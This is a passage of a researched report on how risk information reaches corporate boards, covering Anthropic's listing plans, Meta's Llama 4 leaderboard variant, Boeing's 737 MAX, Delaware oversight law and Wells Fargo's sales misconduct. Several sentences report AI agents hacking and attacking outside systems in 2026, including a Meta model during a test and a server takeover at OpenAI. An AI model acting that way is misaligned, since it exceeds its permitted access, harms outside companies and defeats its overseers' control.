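On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay on slowing the race to build stronger AI. According to the news agency ANI, he committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

METR had already tried something similar. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an assessment, from 16 February to 16 March 2026, of the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, except where noted, no company made METR redact anything important to its conclusions. But the assessment period ended before the earliest of Anthropic's known hacking incidents in April, which suggests that a permanent presence might be better than a visit.

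An embedded evaluator could read a test's logs instead of a summary, and interview the five dissenting employees instead of relying on the company's account of what they meant. If evaluators reported only to the chief executive, they would add another step to the reporting chain. They would give the board and the trust a second source of information if they could choose what to examine, brief the trustees without managers present, and publish without a veto.

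Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public make such independence more important. On 1 June 2026 it submitted a confidential draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gave outsiders no new information about the trust or the risk reports. A public prospectus would have to describe the company's governance and main risks, and investors could sue over material misstatements in it. Managers would therefore have a legal reason to keep their risk reports consistent with what they tell investors.

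A listing would also give them more to lose from bad news. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that the company had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and might go public before OpenAI. At that valuation, a risk report that moved the share price by 1 per cent would change the company's value by almost $10 billion.

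## Meta: overstated model results and restricted risk research

Meta already has the public shareholders that Anthropic is preparing to seek, but they cannot outvote its founder, Mark Zuckerberg. He is chief executive and chairman, and a special class of shares gives him roughly 60 per cent of the votes. In 2025 Meta was accused of making an AI model look better than it was. Employees also accused it of suppressing research into harm to children and ignoring serious weaknesses in WhatsApp's security.

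### The version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard

In January 2025 Zuckerberg told investors that he wanted Llama 4, Meta's next family of AI models, to lead the field. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with a freely available model that rivalled the best American ones. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in early April that Meta had postponed Llama 4 at least twice, partly because it had done worse than expected on reasoning and maths tests. According to Windows Central, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later blamed the model's failure on pressure from Zuckerberg to develop AI too fast.

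Meta released Llama 4 on the first weekend of April. In its announcement, which Willison reproduced, Meta claimed that a model called Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on many widely reported tests. Meta also reported that "an experimental chat version" of Maverick scored 1417 on LMArena. LMArena runs a public leaderboard, also known as Chatbot Arena, on which users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. These votes determine each model's rating.

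That score put Maverick second, but The Decoder reported that it fell to fifth when LMArena adjusted for the length and formatting of answers. Meta had released a different version for download. Two days after the launch, LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model on the leaderboard to appeal to human voters, according to Willison. Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that the company experimented with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was optimised for chat.

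LMArena then ranked the version Meta had actually released. It came 32nd, behind GPT-4o and older models from Anthropic and Google, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Maverick did better on an index that combines many tests, compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. Its *Llama 4 Maverick* page places the model 15th of the 101 that Epoch AI was tracking at the time.

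Meta did not tell a plain lie, because its announcement used the word "experimental", but it left out the fact customers most needed, that the high-scoring model was not the one on offer. Meta's claim to have beaten GPT-4o may also have been true of the tests it chose, even though voters preferred GPT-4o to the released Maverick.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

Meta tested many versions of its models on the leaderboard before the launch. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants from Meta in anonymous match-ups sampled from the site between January and March 2025, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and has its own models on LMArena.

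A company can honestly test 27 variants, but reporting only the best score can mislead even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a company enters five identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1300. Different voters judge each copy against different opponents, so the scores vary by chance. The copies score 1288, 1296, 1301, 1304 and 1311. These scores average 1300, but a company that publishes only the highest overstates the model's rating by 11 points.

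The inflation grows with the number of attempts and the random error in each score. The table below shows the average best score for identical copies with a true rating of 1300, assuming the errors follow a bell curve. The typical error is the standard deviation of a single score.

| Copies tested | Average best score, typical error 10 points | Average best score, typical error 5 points |
|---|---|---|
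| 1 | 1300 | 1300 |
| 2 | 1306 | 1303 |
| 10 | 1315 | 1308 |
| 27 | 1320 | 1310 |
| 50 | 1322 | 1311 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four models from other companies or laboratories between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

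LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but a company exploits that noise when it keeps the higher score. LMArena had a stronger objection to the paper's estimates of how much a company could gain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the gain at about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. These figures come from simulations, and LMArena pointed out that they depend on how much the authors assumed the variants would differ. LMArena put the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which matches the last row of the table for a typical error of 5 points, and said the gain disappears as new votes come in.

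If LMArena is right about the size of the effect, luck could have moved Maverick up a few places, but probably not from 32nd to second. The gap arose mainly because Meta had entered a different model, tuned for the people who vote on the site. Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private variants, so they could not show that Meta had picked the highest-scoring one.

LMArena also said that it published a score only for the model a company released. Willison found this answer disappointing, because a company could still test dozens of variants, release the winner and leave the other scores unpublished. In Maverick's case, the rule also failed to ensure that the public got the model on the leaderboard. LMArena has since promised to mark a model's score as provisional until it receives 2,000 new votes if the company tested more than ten variants in parallel before release.

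A director shown the score of 1417 would have needed to ask how many versions the team had tried and whether customers would get the version that was scored. The same questions apply to risk tests. A team that tries ten versions of a safeguard and reports the one that blocked the most attacks will probably overstate how well it works, unless it runs a fresh test on that version.

### What Zuckerberg knew

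Soon after the launch, people online accused Meta of training Llama 4 on test sets, the questions and answers that researchers use to measure models. A model trained on them can score well by remembering the answers. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI group, said the accusation was "simply not true". Neowin also reported that a Meta executive had denied manipulating the scores.

LeCun contradicted part of that denial in a Financial Times interview published in January 2026, as he was leaving Meta to found his own company. He said the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He did not say that anyone had trained on test sets, so Al-Dahle's denial on that point may still be true. LeCun's account calls for some caution because the group that built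 Llama 4 was separate from his research laboratory and he left on poor terms with the new leaders of Meta's AI work, but it fits what LMArena had already found.

LeCun said Zuckerberg was "really upset", lost confidence in everyone involved and "sidelined the entire GenAI organization", The Decoder reported. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14 billion for a stake in the data company Scale AI and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new AI group.

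Zuckerberg's anger suggests that his own staff may have misled him. If he had approved the special version, he would have had less reason to lose confidence in the people who entered it. But he may have known about it and been angry that the model was weak, or that outsiders had noticed. An investigator would need the results his staff gave him before the launch to tell which explanation is right, but Meta has not published those results or anything it may have told the other directors. The public therefore knows that Meta's advertising was misleading, but not whether its internal reports were.

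If the staff did mislead Zuckerberg, competition is a plausible cause. He had publicly promised that Llama 4 would lead, and the model had reportedly missed its targets, so its builders had a reason to tell him it had caught up. Competition would then have distorted reports before they reached the chief executive, whereas the accusations at OpenAI concerned what the chief executive told others. But fear of disappointing a powerful boss would have had much the same effect, and nobody on the team cites a rival as the reason for its choices in any published message.

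### Lawyers and research on children

On 8 September 2025 The Washington Post reported that current and former Meta employees had given Congress documents about research into children's safety in virtual reality. NDTV's *Ex-WhatsApp Executive Sues Meta Over Alleged Security Failures* (2025) also mentioned their claim that Meta had suppressed research. According to the Post, Meta's lawyers began screening, editing and sometimes vetoing sensitive studies after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal research in 2021. The lawyers suggested that researchers either involve them, so that legal privilege would protect the findings from disclosure in court, or word the findings more vaguely.

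One former researcher, Jason Sattizahn, described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said strangers in virtual reality had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn said his boss ordered the recording and the written record of the teenager's claim deleted. He and another former researcher, Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee the day after the Post's report.

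Meta replied that the employees had stitched together a few examples to fit a false narrative. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, for its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022. It also said that privacy rules require companies to delete information about children under 13 collected without a parent's consent.

The number of studies shows that research continued, but not which questions the lawyers stopped researchers from asking. Legal review can also improve a study, for example by protecting the people in it or removing claims that go beyond the data. The suggested changes differ in how much they would hide from directors. The board can still read a document that legal privilege keeps from the company's opponents, but a vague finding or a vetoed study leaves directors as poorly informed as the public.

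If the employees' account is right, fear of lawsuits and bad publicity explains the screening better than competition does. The lawyers reportedly changed their approach after Haugen's leak, not in response to a competitor's product. Meta wanted to grow in virtual reality, so commercial hopes may have contributed, but a monopolist would also want to avoid evidence that its product harmed children.

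The employees gave their documents to Congress, which does not decide whether such claims are true. In a related lawsuit filed in 2023, state attorneys general accuse Meta of designing features on Instagram and Facebook that harm children. In August 2026 a federal appeals court dismissed Meta's appeal and refused to delay the trial, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026). Meta also asked the trial judge to penalize the states for allegedly losing evidence by barring a whistleblower from testifying. The judge refused, calling the request an obvious attempt "to eliminate a strong witness", according to Law360's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial*.

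### The security manager who wrote to Zuckerberg

On the day of the Post's report, Attaullah Baig, who says he was WhatsApp's head of security, sued Meta for retaliating against him. *Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit* (Hendrix, 2025) describes Baig's claim that a test in September 2021 showed that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data and could move or steal it without leaving a trace. In October 2022 he told WhatsApp's leaders that the company had no full list of the data it held and could not reliably detect a breach, and that attackers were taking over about 100,000 accounts a day.

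Baig also says in his complaint that he wrote to Zuckerberg and Meta's general counsel, alleging that the central security team had falsified reports to cover up decisions not to fix some of the risks. Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025) reported that Meta dismissed him in February 2025, less than two months after he told Zuckerberg he had gone to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

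Meta says that it dismissed Baig for poor performance, which several senior engineers had confirmed, and that he was a lower-level engineer who exaggerated his role. It also points out that the Labor Department rejected his initial retaliation complaint, as NDTV reported. Baig alleges that the company blocked protections against account takeovers because it put user growth first. That would be a commercial motive, but not necessarily a response to competition.

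Part of Baig's lawsuit has survived after several attempts. In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed it because he had not adequately alleged that he had reported violations of securities rules, but left him free to try again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). In September a judge allowed part of a revised complaint to proceed, according to Berg's *Meta Trims But Can't End Cybersecurity Pro's Retaliation Suit* (2026).

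Meta then argued that the fourth version of the complaint still failed to show that the managers who allegedly retaliated knew about the legally protected reports (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*). On 27 November the judge ruled that Meta and three executives must face the retaliation claim because Baig had plausibly alleged that they knew of or suspected those reports (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Must Face Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit*).

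At this stage a judge asks whether the allegations would be enough if true, so the ruling does not establish that anyone falsified a security report. A trial might not establish it either, since the remaining claim concerns how Meta treated Baig. But Meta's defence shows that a company can benefit in court if the managers who dismissed an employee never received that employee's warning, which gives it a reason not to pass warnings on widely.

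### A board that cannot outvote the chief executive

Because Zuckerberg has the final say at Meta, it is harder to tell whom a slanted report would mislead. If LeCun's account is right, Llama 4's builders may have misled Zuckerberg himself. He had a strong interest in the truth because he was about to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI. He could protect himself without the board's help by having a separate team test each model and report directly to him. Such a team might also have noticed sooner when one of Meta's models attacked outside systems during a test in 2026.

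Baig says he warned Zuckerberg in writing. If he did, the warning reached the chairman of the board, but there is no public evidence that the other directors saw it. A chairman who is also the chief executive can receive a complaint about his own managers and decide alone whether the board needs to discuss it.

The other directors could try to dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he has enough shareholder votes to replace them. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, lost their fight with Altman because staff and an investor sided with him. Meta's directors can still ask for raw test results, hire their own experts, put objections in the minutes, or resign and explain why. These steps work mainly by embarrassing the company or creating evidence for a later lawsuit, and they depend on the directors knowing that something is wrong.

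Adams and Ferreira's theory suggests that such a weak board has one advantage. Chief executives withhold information partly because they fear interference, and Zuckerberg has little to fear from directors he can replace. He may therefore tell them more than a less secure chief executive would, though he also has less need to tell them anything.

Regulators have already tried to give Meta's directors a source of information that Zuckerberg does not control. A settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, which took effect in 2020, required a privacy committee of independent directors and an outside assessor who reports to it. The settlement also made it hard for Zuckerberg to remove the committee's members by himself. It covers WhatsApp, and several of the failures Baig alleges would violate it. If his account is accurate, someone with access to the committee's papers could check whether the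 assessor found the same weaknesses or relied on reports that the security team had falsified.

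## Boeing's 737 MAX: a board without safety reports, and the legal duty to have them

Regulators made Meta's board set up a privacy committee, but nobody had required Boeing's board to have a committee on aircraft safety, and it had none until August 2019. By then two 737 MAX airliners had crashed, one off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and one in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

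The fullest public accounts of what went wrong inside Boeing come from Congress and a Delaware court. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after an 18-month investigation that collected about 600,000 pages of records. In Delaware, pension funds that held Boeing shares sued the directors for failing to oversee safety. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) allowed the main claim to proceed. The judge had to treat the shareholders' allegations as true at that stage, and the case settled before a trial could test them. But the allegations drew partly on Boeing's own board papers, which the shareholders had obtained before suing.

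### A hurried answer to Airbus

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul jet with engines that burned about 15 per cent less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft to replace the 737, a design from the 1960s. In July 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, ordered 260 jets from Airbus. It also said it would buy 100 737s with new engines, which Boeing had not yet decided to build. About six weeks later Boeing's board approved the 737 with new engines, named the 737 MAX.

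Fitting new engines was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft, and it let airlines keep using their 737 pilots. Simulator training would have reduced that advantage, so Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, required it. According to a letter from the committee's leaders, DeFazio and Larsen, Boeing was marketing the MAX as needing no simulator training by 2014, years before the FAA had decided whether to require it. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reported that pressure to compete with the A320neo also led Boeing to cut costs.

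The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the aircraft's nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could repeatedly force the nose down when the aircraft was flying normally. The sensor failed on both flights, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down, more than 20 times on the first.

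### Warnings that stopped below the board

Boeing's staff had evidence of the danger years before the crashes. In 2012 a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator, and found the result catastrophic. In 2015 an engineer asked whether a single sensor failure would make the aircraft vulnerable. Boeing still kept the single-sensor design, and in 2016 made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds.

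Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, approved that redesign. He told the committee he had not known that MCAS depended on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or how long the test pilot had taken to respond. If so, the crucial facts were lost several levels below the board. Teal could have briefed the directors honestly and still omitted those facts, much as the leaders of OpenAI's security response could not have reported a message board they didn't know about.

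Staff also kept information from the regulator, and here the commercial motive is clearer. According to notes of a 2013 meeting, staff planned to describe MCAS outside the company as part of an existing system, because presenting it as a new function might mean more certification work and more training. Boeing wanted to avoid extra training because that helped the MAX compete with the A320neo. In 2016 Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022, but the 2013 notes remain some of the best evidence in any of these cases that competitive pressure led staff to shade what they reported.

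An internal Boeing survey from November 2016 suggests why some employees might not have pressed their concerns. It covered staff on Boeing's payroll whom the FAA had authorised to approve designs on its behalf. DeFazio and Larsen reported that 39 per cent of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. According to a Wall Street Journal article copied to a pilots' forum as *From WSJ*, more than 500 people answered, and over 80 per cent were confident that Boeing had procedures for dealing with such pressure.

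BloombergQuint's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* reported that the survey covered people working on a range of airliners, not just the MAX. The survey therefore can't show how much of the pressure on staff came from competition with Airbus. An individual gave Congress the results, which Boeing had not included in its formal disclosures. Directors could have used them to ask which approvals staff had felt pushed to give, but there is no public evidence that the board saw them.

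### What the directors received

None of the board's five standing committees had a charter that mentioned aircraft safety. The Audit Committee was responsible for risk in general but concentrated on financial risk. According to Zurn, it never mentioned "safety" in connection with the MAX between the start of development and the grounding of the fleet in March 2019. The full board had no regular safety item on its agenda. Managers stressed production, cost and sales in their reports to the directors. They reported on safety irregularly, and what they said was mostly favourable.

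Managers had little need to distort safety reports that the board never requested. The shareholders' allegations describe the last of the five reporting failures, in which nobody commissions the report. That failure probably did more damage at Boeing than any false statement to the directors.

The race to build the MAX did not create this gap. John Briggs, who retired from the board in 2011, the year it approved the aircraft, said it "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety. The shareholders blamed Boeing's 1997 takeover of McDonnell Douglas, after which executives allegedly put cutting costs ahead of engineering. Boeing was already competing with Airbus, and that competition may have encouraged the change, but any management that wanted higher profits would have encouraged it too.

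### Between the crashes

After the first crash, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, assured the directors that the MAX was safe and disputed press reports that Boeing had withheld information about MCAS. The directors held their first conference call on the crash 25 days after it, and attendance was optional. At the regular December meeting, the board's papers on the crash focused on restoring profitability and efficiency. When the Audit Committee discussed risk, it focused on the 787's supply chain. In February the board discussed raising the MAX's monthly production rate and decided to postpone any investigation of its own.

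Muilenburg may have shaded his assurances, depending on what he knew when he gave them. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission accused him and Boeing of telling the public that the MAX was safe after an internal review had found that MCAS needed fixing. Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The case concerned investors, so it did not settle whether he misled the board.

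The directors also received at least one warning that did not come through Muilenburg. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the MAX, had urged Boeing in mid-2018 to pause production because workers were exhausted and errors were mounting. He retired that August and wrote to Muilenburg in December. On 19 February 2019, 19 days before the second crash, he sent all the directors a four-page letter asking them to look into his concerns and pass them to the accident investigators. He says none of the directors replied.

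According to Zurn's opinion, employees' safety complaints stopped with management. Pierson's letter was an exception, but he had to send it to the board himself, after he had retired and his approaches to managers had failed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the production problems he described contributed to either crash, and he had not known about the flaws in MCAS, so acting on his letter might not have prevented the second crash. But the directors received the letter directly, so they cannot blame their failure to reply on what managers chose to tell them.

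### How Delaware law came to require safety reports

Directors of a Delaware corporation have a duty to ensure that information about serious problems can reach them. The duty comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a health-care company that paid roughly $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors for referrals. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate information and reporting system. He also made it very hard to hold them liable, by requiring a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, and approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing.

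In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach and set out two ways to breach the duty. Directors can utterly fail to set up any reporting system, or they can set one up and consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring a red flag. In both cases, they breach the duty only if they know they are not doing their job. The court treated this as disloyalty rather than carelessness. Delaware companies can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty. The directors in *Stone* won because their bank had a compliance programme, even though the programme had failed to prevent violations that cost the bank $50 million in penalties.

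*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty stricter for a company's most important risks. Contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people. Managers had received reports of listeria for years, but the board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety, and did not require managers to pass on such reports. The Delaware Supreme Court held that it was not enough for Blue Bell to follow food regulations to some extent and for managers to discuss operations with the board. Because the company made only ice cream, its business depended on that ice cream being safe to eat, so the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor food safety themselves.

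Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* notes that courts have since applied this reasoning to a drug company and a car-parts company. The case against the drug company, Clovis Oncology, offers the closest parallel to a capability evaluation. Clovis was racing AstraZeneca to market a lung-cancer drug, and reported that tumours had shrunk in about 60 per cent of patients. The trial's rules allowed only responses confirmed by later scans, but that figure included unconfirmed ones. The confirmed rate was 28 to 34 per cent, depending on the dose. Shareholders alleged that the directors had seen signs of the improper counting and done nothing. The court let the claim proceed in 2019, but no trial established the facts.

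In the Boeing case, Zurn found that the shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of breach. They alleged that the board had no system for monitoring aircraft safety and that it had ignored the first crash, which was a red flag. Boeing's compliance with FAA rules did not excuse the directors from monitoring safety. Zurn inferred that the directors knew their efforts fell short, partly because Boeing had exaggerated those efforts in public after the second crash.

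The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to Boeing, not to the victims' families. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation or product safety and to appoint an ombudsman for staff who certify aircraft. The defendants admitted no wrongdoing.

In *McDonald's* (January 2023), Vice Chancellor Travis Laster extended the duty of oversight to officers, the senior executives who run a company. Shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the head of human resources, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had himself harassed colleagues. Laster held that officers must gather information about their own areas and report red flags to their superiors or the board. They may also have to report an especially serious warning sign in another department. Like directors, officers are liable only if they act in bad faith. Laster dismissed the case about five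 weeks later because the directors had responded to the warnings and could decide whether the company should sue Fairhurst.

### Why most claims fail

A shareholder who sues over poor oversight is asserting the company's claim, and the directors normally decide whether a company sues. The shareholder must therefore present specific facts showing that at least half the board could not make that decision impartially, usually because those directors might be liable themselves. The shareholder must do this before their lawyers can demand documents or question witnesses in the lawsuit. The claim against Boeing's officers failed at this step because Zurn found no sufficient reason why the board could not decide whether to pursue it.

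Shareholders can inspect some company records before suing, and years of board minutes that never mention safety are powerful evidence against directors. But since 2025 Delaware has mostly limited these inspections to formal records such as minutes and board papers, so future plaintiffs may find it harder to get emails that show what directors knew.

Bad faith is the hardest thing to prove. A board does not breach the duty by being slow, badly advised or wrong, and directors can generally rely in good faith on what officers tell them. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, placed the decision in a recent series of cases that followed a "corporate trauma" over product safety. Such disasters make it easier to argue that no honest director could have overlooked the risk.

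Courts are also reluctant to hold directors liable when the company has not broken a law. In 2020 SolarWinds, a software company, revealed that hackers had used its product to enter the systems of thousands of customers. Its full board had not discussed cybersecurity for 26 months. Shareholders sued the directors. The Court of Chancery accepted that cybersecurity was central to the business but dismissed the case in 2022, mainly because the shareholders had not shown that the directors let the company break the law or otherwise acted in bad faith.

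### What the duty could mean for AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are both Delaware corporations, and each depends largely on a single family of AI models. A Delaware court could therefore treat the safety of those models as central to the business, as Delaware courts have done with product safety at an ice cream maker and an aircraft maker. The risks most likely to qualify are models helping people make weapons, poor security around the models, and agents breaking into other companies' systems. Any of these could kill people, ruin the company or break the law. A poor score on a public leaderboard, by contrast, is an ordinary business problem.

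The table compares Boeing's arrangements with those that OpenAI and Anthropic have made public.

| What courts look for | Boeing before the second crash | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body responsible for safety | None | Safety and Security Committee | The board, with briefings for the trust |
| Safety reports on a regular schedule | None | Briefings from managers, with no published timetable | A risk report every three to six months |
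| A rule that warnings must reach directors | None | The committee's chair gets the safety information that other directors get | Quarterly updates on complaints and prompt notice of serious proven breaches |

Either company would probably defeat a claim that it had no reporting system. But courts ask whether directors tried in good faith to set one up, not whether its reports are accurate, so a committee that receives a slanted summary every quarter may satisfy the law and still learn very little.

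A claim that directors ignored a warning would depend on how they responded to it. OpenAI paused training after the attack on Hugging Face and later shelved a model, whereas Boeing's directors discussed building more aircraft. Such a claim against OpenAI's board is therefore weak unless the directors had already heard about the agents in May, June or early July.

The officers' duty to report red flags may be more useful, because it applies to the people who see the raw results. The leaders of OpenAI's response to the server takeover in July 2026 might have breached this duty if they deliberately kept the takeover from their superiors to protect a release date. They probably did not breach it if they thought they had fixed the problem.

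The legal gap that helped SolarWinds' directors is narrowing for AI companies. When safety frameworks were voluntary, a company could ignore its own thresholds without breaking the law. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so directors who knowingly let managers ignore it could be permitting a legal violation. Shareholders have already sued Meta's directors over a similar obligation, accusing them of letting Facebook violate a 2012 privacy order. The defendants settled on the second day of trial in July 2025 and later agreed to pay $190 million.

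No Delaware court appears to have ruled on an oversight claim about the dangers of an AI model. Marcus's argument for holding OpenAI's directors liable is about what the law should do. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, doubted that the unusual structures of OpenAI and Anthropic could resist pressure to pursue profit.

Both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This makes it harder for directors to argue that safety was a side issue. The conditions Delaware negotiated with OpenAI go further, requiring directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions. But members of the public cannot sue to enforce the balance, and shareholders can sue only if they own at least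 2 per cent of the company, or about $19 billion at Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion. Once a company's shares trade on a national exchange, a $2 million stake is enough.

These limits apply to suits about the balancing of interests, so a smaller shareholder could probably still bring an ordinary oversight claim. It is harder to find one who wants to, because shares in OpenAI and Anthropic belong mostly to founders, employees and large investors, who gain if the company beats its rivals and lose if a lawsuit damages it. Pension funds could buy shares in an AI company after a public listing, and one of the pension funds that sued Boeing's directors held only about 9,000 shares.

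Even a willing shareholder can recover only the company's losses. If a rushed model harms outsiders but earns the company more than it costs, there may be nothing to recover. A state attorney general does not need to own shares or show a loss to investors, so Delaware's investigation of OpenAI can go further than a shareholder suit could.

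## Wells Fargo and JPMorgan: risk figures that shrank on the way up

At both Wells Fargo and JPMorgan, someone already had a larger figure than the one reported. Unlike Boeing's directors, who never asked for regular safety reports, Wells Fargo's directors asked for the total number of employees dismissed for sales misconduct. In May 2015, managers gave them a figure less than a tenth of the actual total. At JPMorgan in 2012, a trading unit that had exceeded its risk limit adopted a new way of calculating risk, and its reported risk fell by half.

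The fullest account of the first case is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which four independent directors commissioned from the law firm Shearman & Sterling. The lawyers conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. But the directors were partly investigating themselves, since the four included Enrique Hernandez, who chaired the board's risk committee, as a paper from the California State Assembly shows. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) called such reports only nominally independent. *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* (Bloxham, 2017) argued that this one had failed at its main tasks. The investigation report's figures and emails are therefore safer to rely on than its judgment of how well the board behaved.

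### Sales targets that half the regions would miss

Wells Fargo's retail division, which ran the branches, expected staff to sell more products every year, mostly to existing customers. Its head, Carrie Tolstedt, and her finance chief, Matthew Raphaelson, set the targets. Managers called them "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Daily rankings compared branches, and staff who fell behind risked a bad review, a public scolding or their jobs.

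Some staff met the targets by opening accounts that customers had not asked for, or moving customers' money between accounts to make new ones look active. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts, and the manager's husband had 21. The share of new accounts that customers funded with more than a trivial sum fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012. Raphaelson knew the danger, and in a 2012 email he quoted the investor Charlie Munger's remark that "high goals increase the percentage of cheating".

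The bank's own investigators had identified the cause much earlier. In August 2004 one of them wrote that cases of staff cheating to meet targets had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year, and that staff feared for their jobs. The investigator recommended reducing or abolishing the targets. The chief auditor and several others received the paper, but a memo to Tolstedt that December omitted its contents.

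The 2004 paper also described two similar banks that had dismissed far fewer people after changing their incentive schemes. If banks in the same market could ease the pressure on staff, competition did not force Wells Fargo to keep it up. Witnesses described an internal motive. One said Tolstedt was "scared to death" that ending an annual January sales drive would hurt the whole year's figures.

### A risk officer who answered to the person she checked

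Wells Fargo let each division run its own risk management. Claudia Russ Anderson, the retail division's risk officer, reported to Tolstedt and only secondarily to the central risk staff. The bank's chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, could not order the division to change anything. He could take a problem to the chief executive or the board, but he relied on Russ Anderson to tell him what was happening in the division.

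Russ Anderson improved the systems for catching cheats, but she also worked to soften written accounts of the cheating. When the head of corporate security drafted a report for the board's audit committee in 2012, she told him it made the problem sound "so much worse than it is". She objected to describing the current situation in slides for a management risk committee because regulators might read them, and preferred to describe it orally.

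Tolstedt also controlled who could talk to Loughlin. Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast branches, told Loughlin in 2012 that the targets were unrealistic. Tolstedt then phoned Stevens and told her not to speak to him again. When Stevens told Loughlin about the instruction, he called it ridiculous, but he had no power to overrule it.

The central functions did not make up for this. Internal audit rated the division's controls "Effective" in 2011 and 2013 because the bank was catching and dismissing offenders. The auditors did not interview branch staff to find out why there were so many. In late 2013 John Stumpf, the chief executive, learned that the division was dismissing about 1 per cent of its staff each year for sales misconduct. He took this as proof that the other 99 per cent were behaving well, although the figure covered only people the bank had caught.

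### How 2,522 became 230

In early 2014, after the Los Angeles Times had exposed the bank's sales practices, the board first heard that they were a significant risk. Over the next year managers said things were improving, and in February 2015 they downgraded the risk from high to medium. In May the Los Angeles city attorney sued the bank, and the risk committee asked for a full briefing, including the total number of employees dismissed across the division.

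Stumpf told the people drafting the paper to include such figures, and a revised draft stated that about 1 per cent of the regional bank's staff had lost their jobs over sales misconduct in each of 2013 and 2014. A lawyer then asked what the percentage was based on. The head of internal investigations defended it and supplied the counts of dismissals and resignations, 1,229 in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014. But someone removed the percentage during a conference call, and none of the participants Shearman & Sterling interviewed could remember why. Emails suggest that Russ Anderson, with Tolstedt's support, argued that the figure was unreliable.

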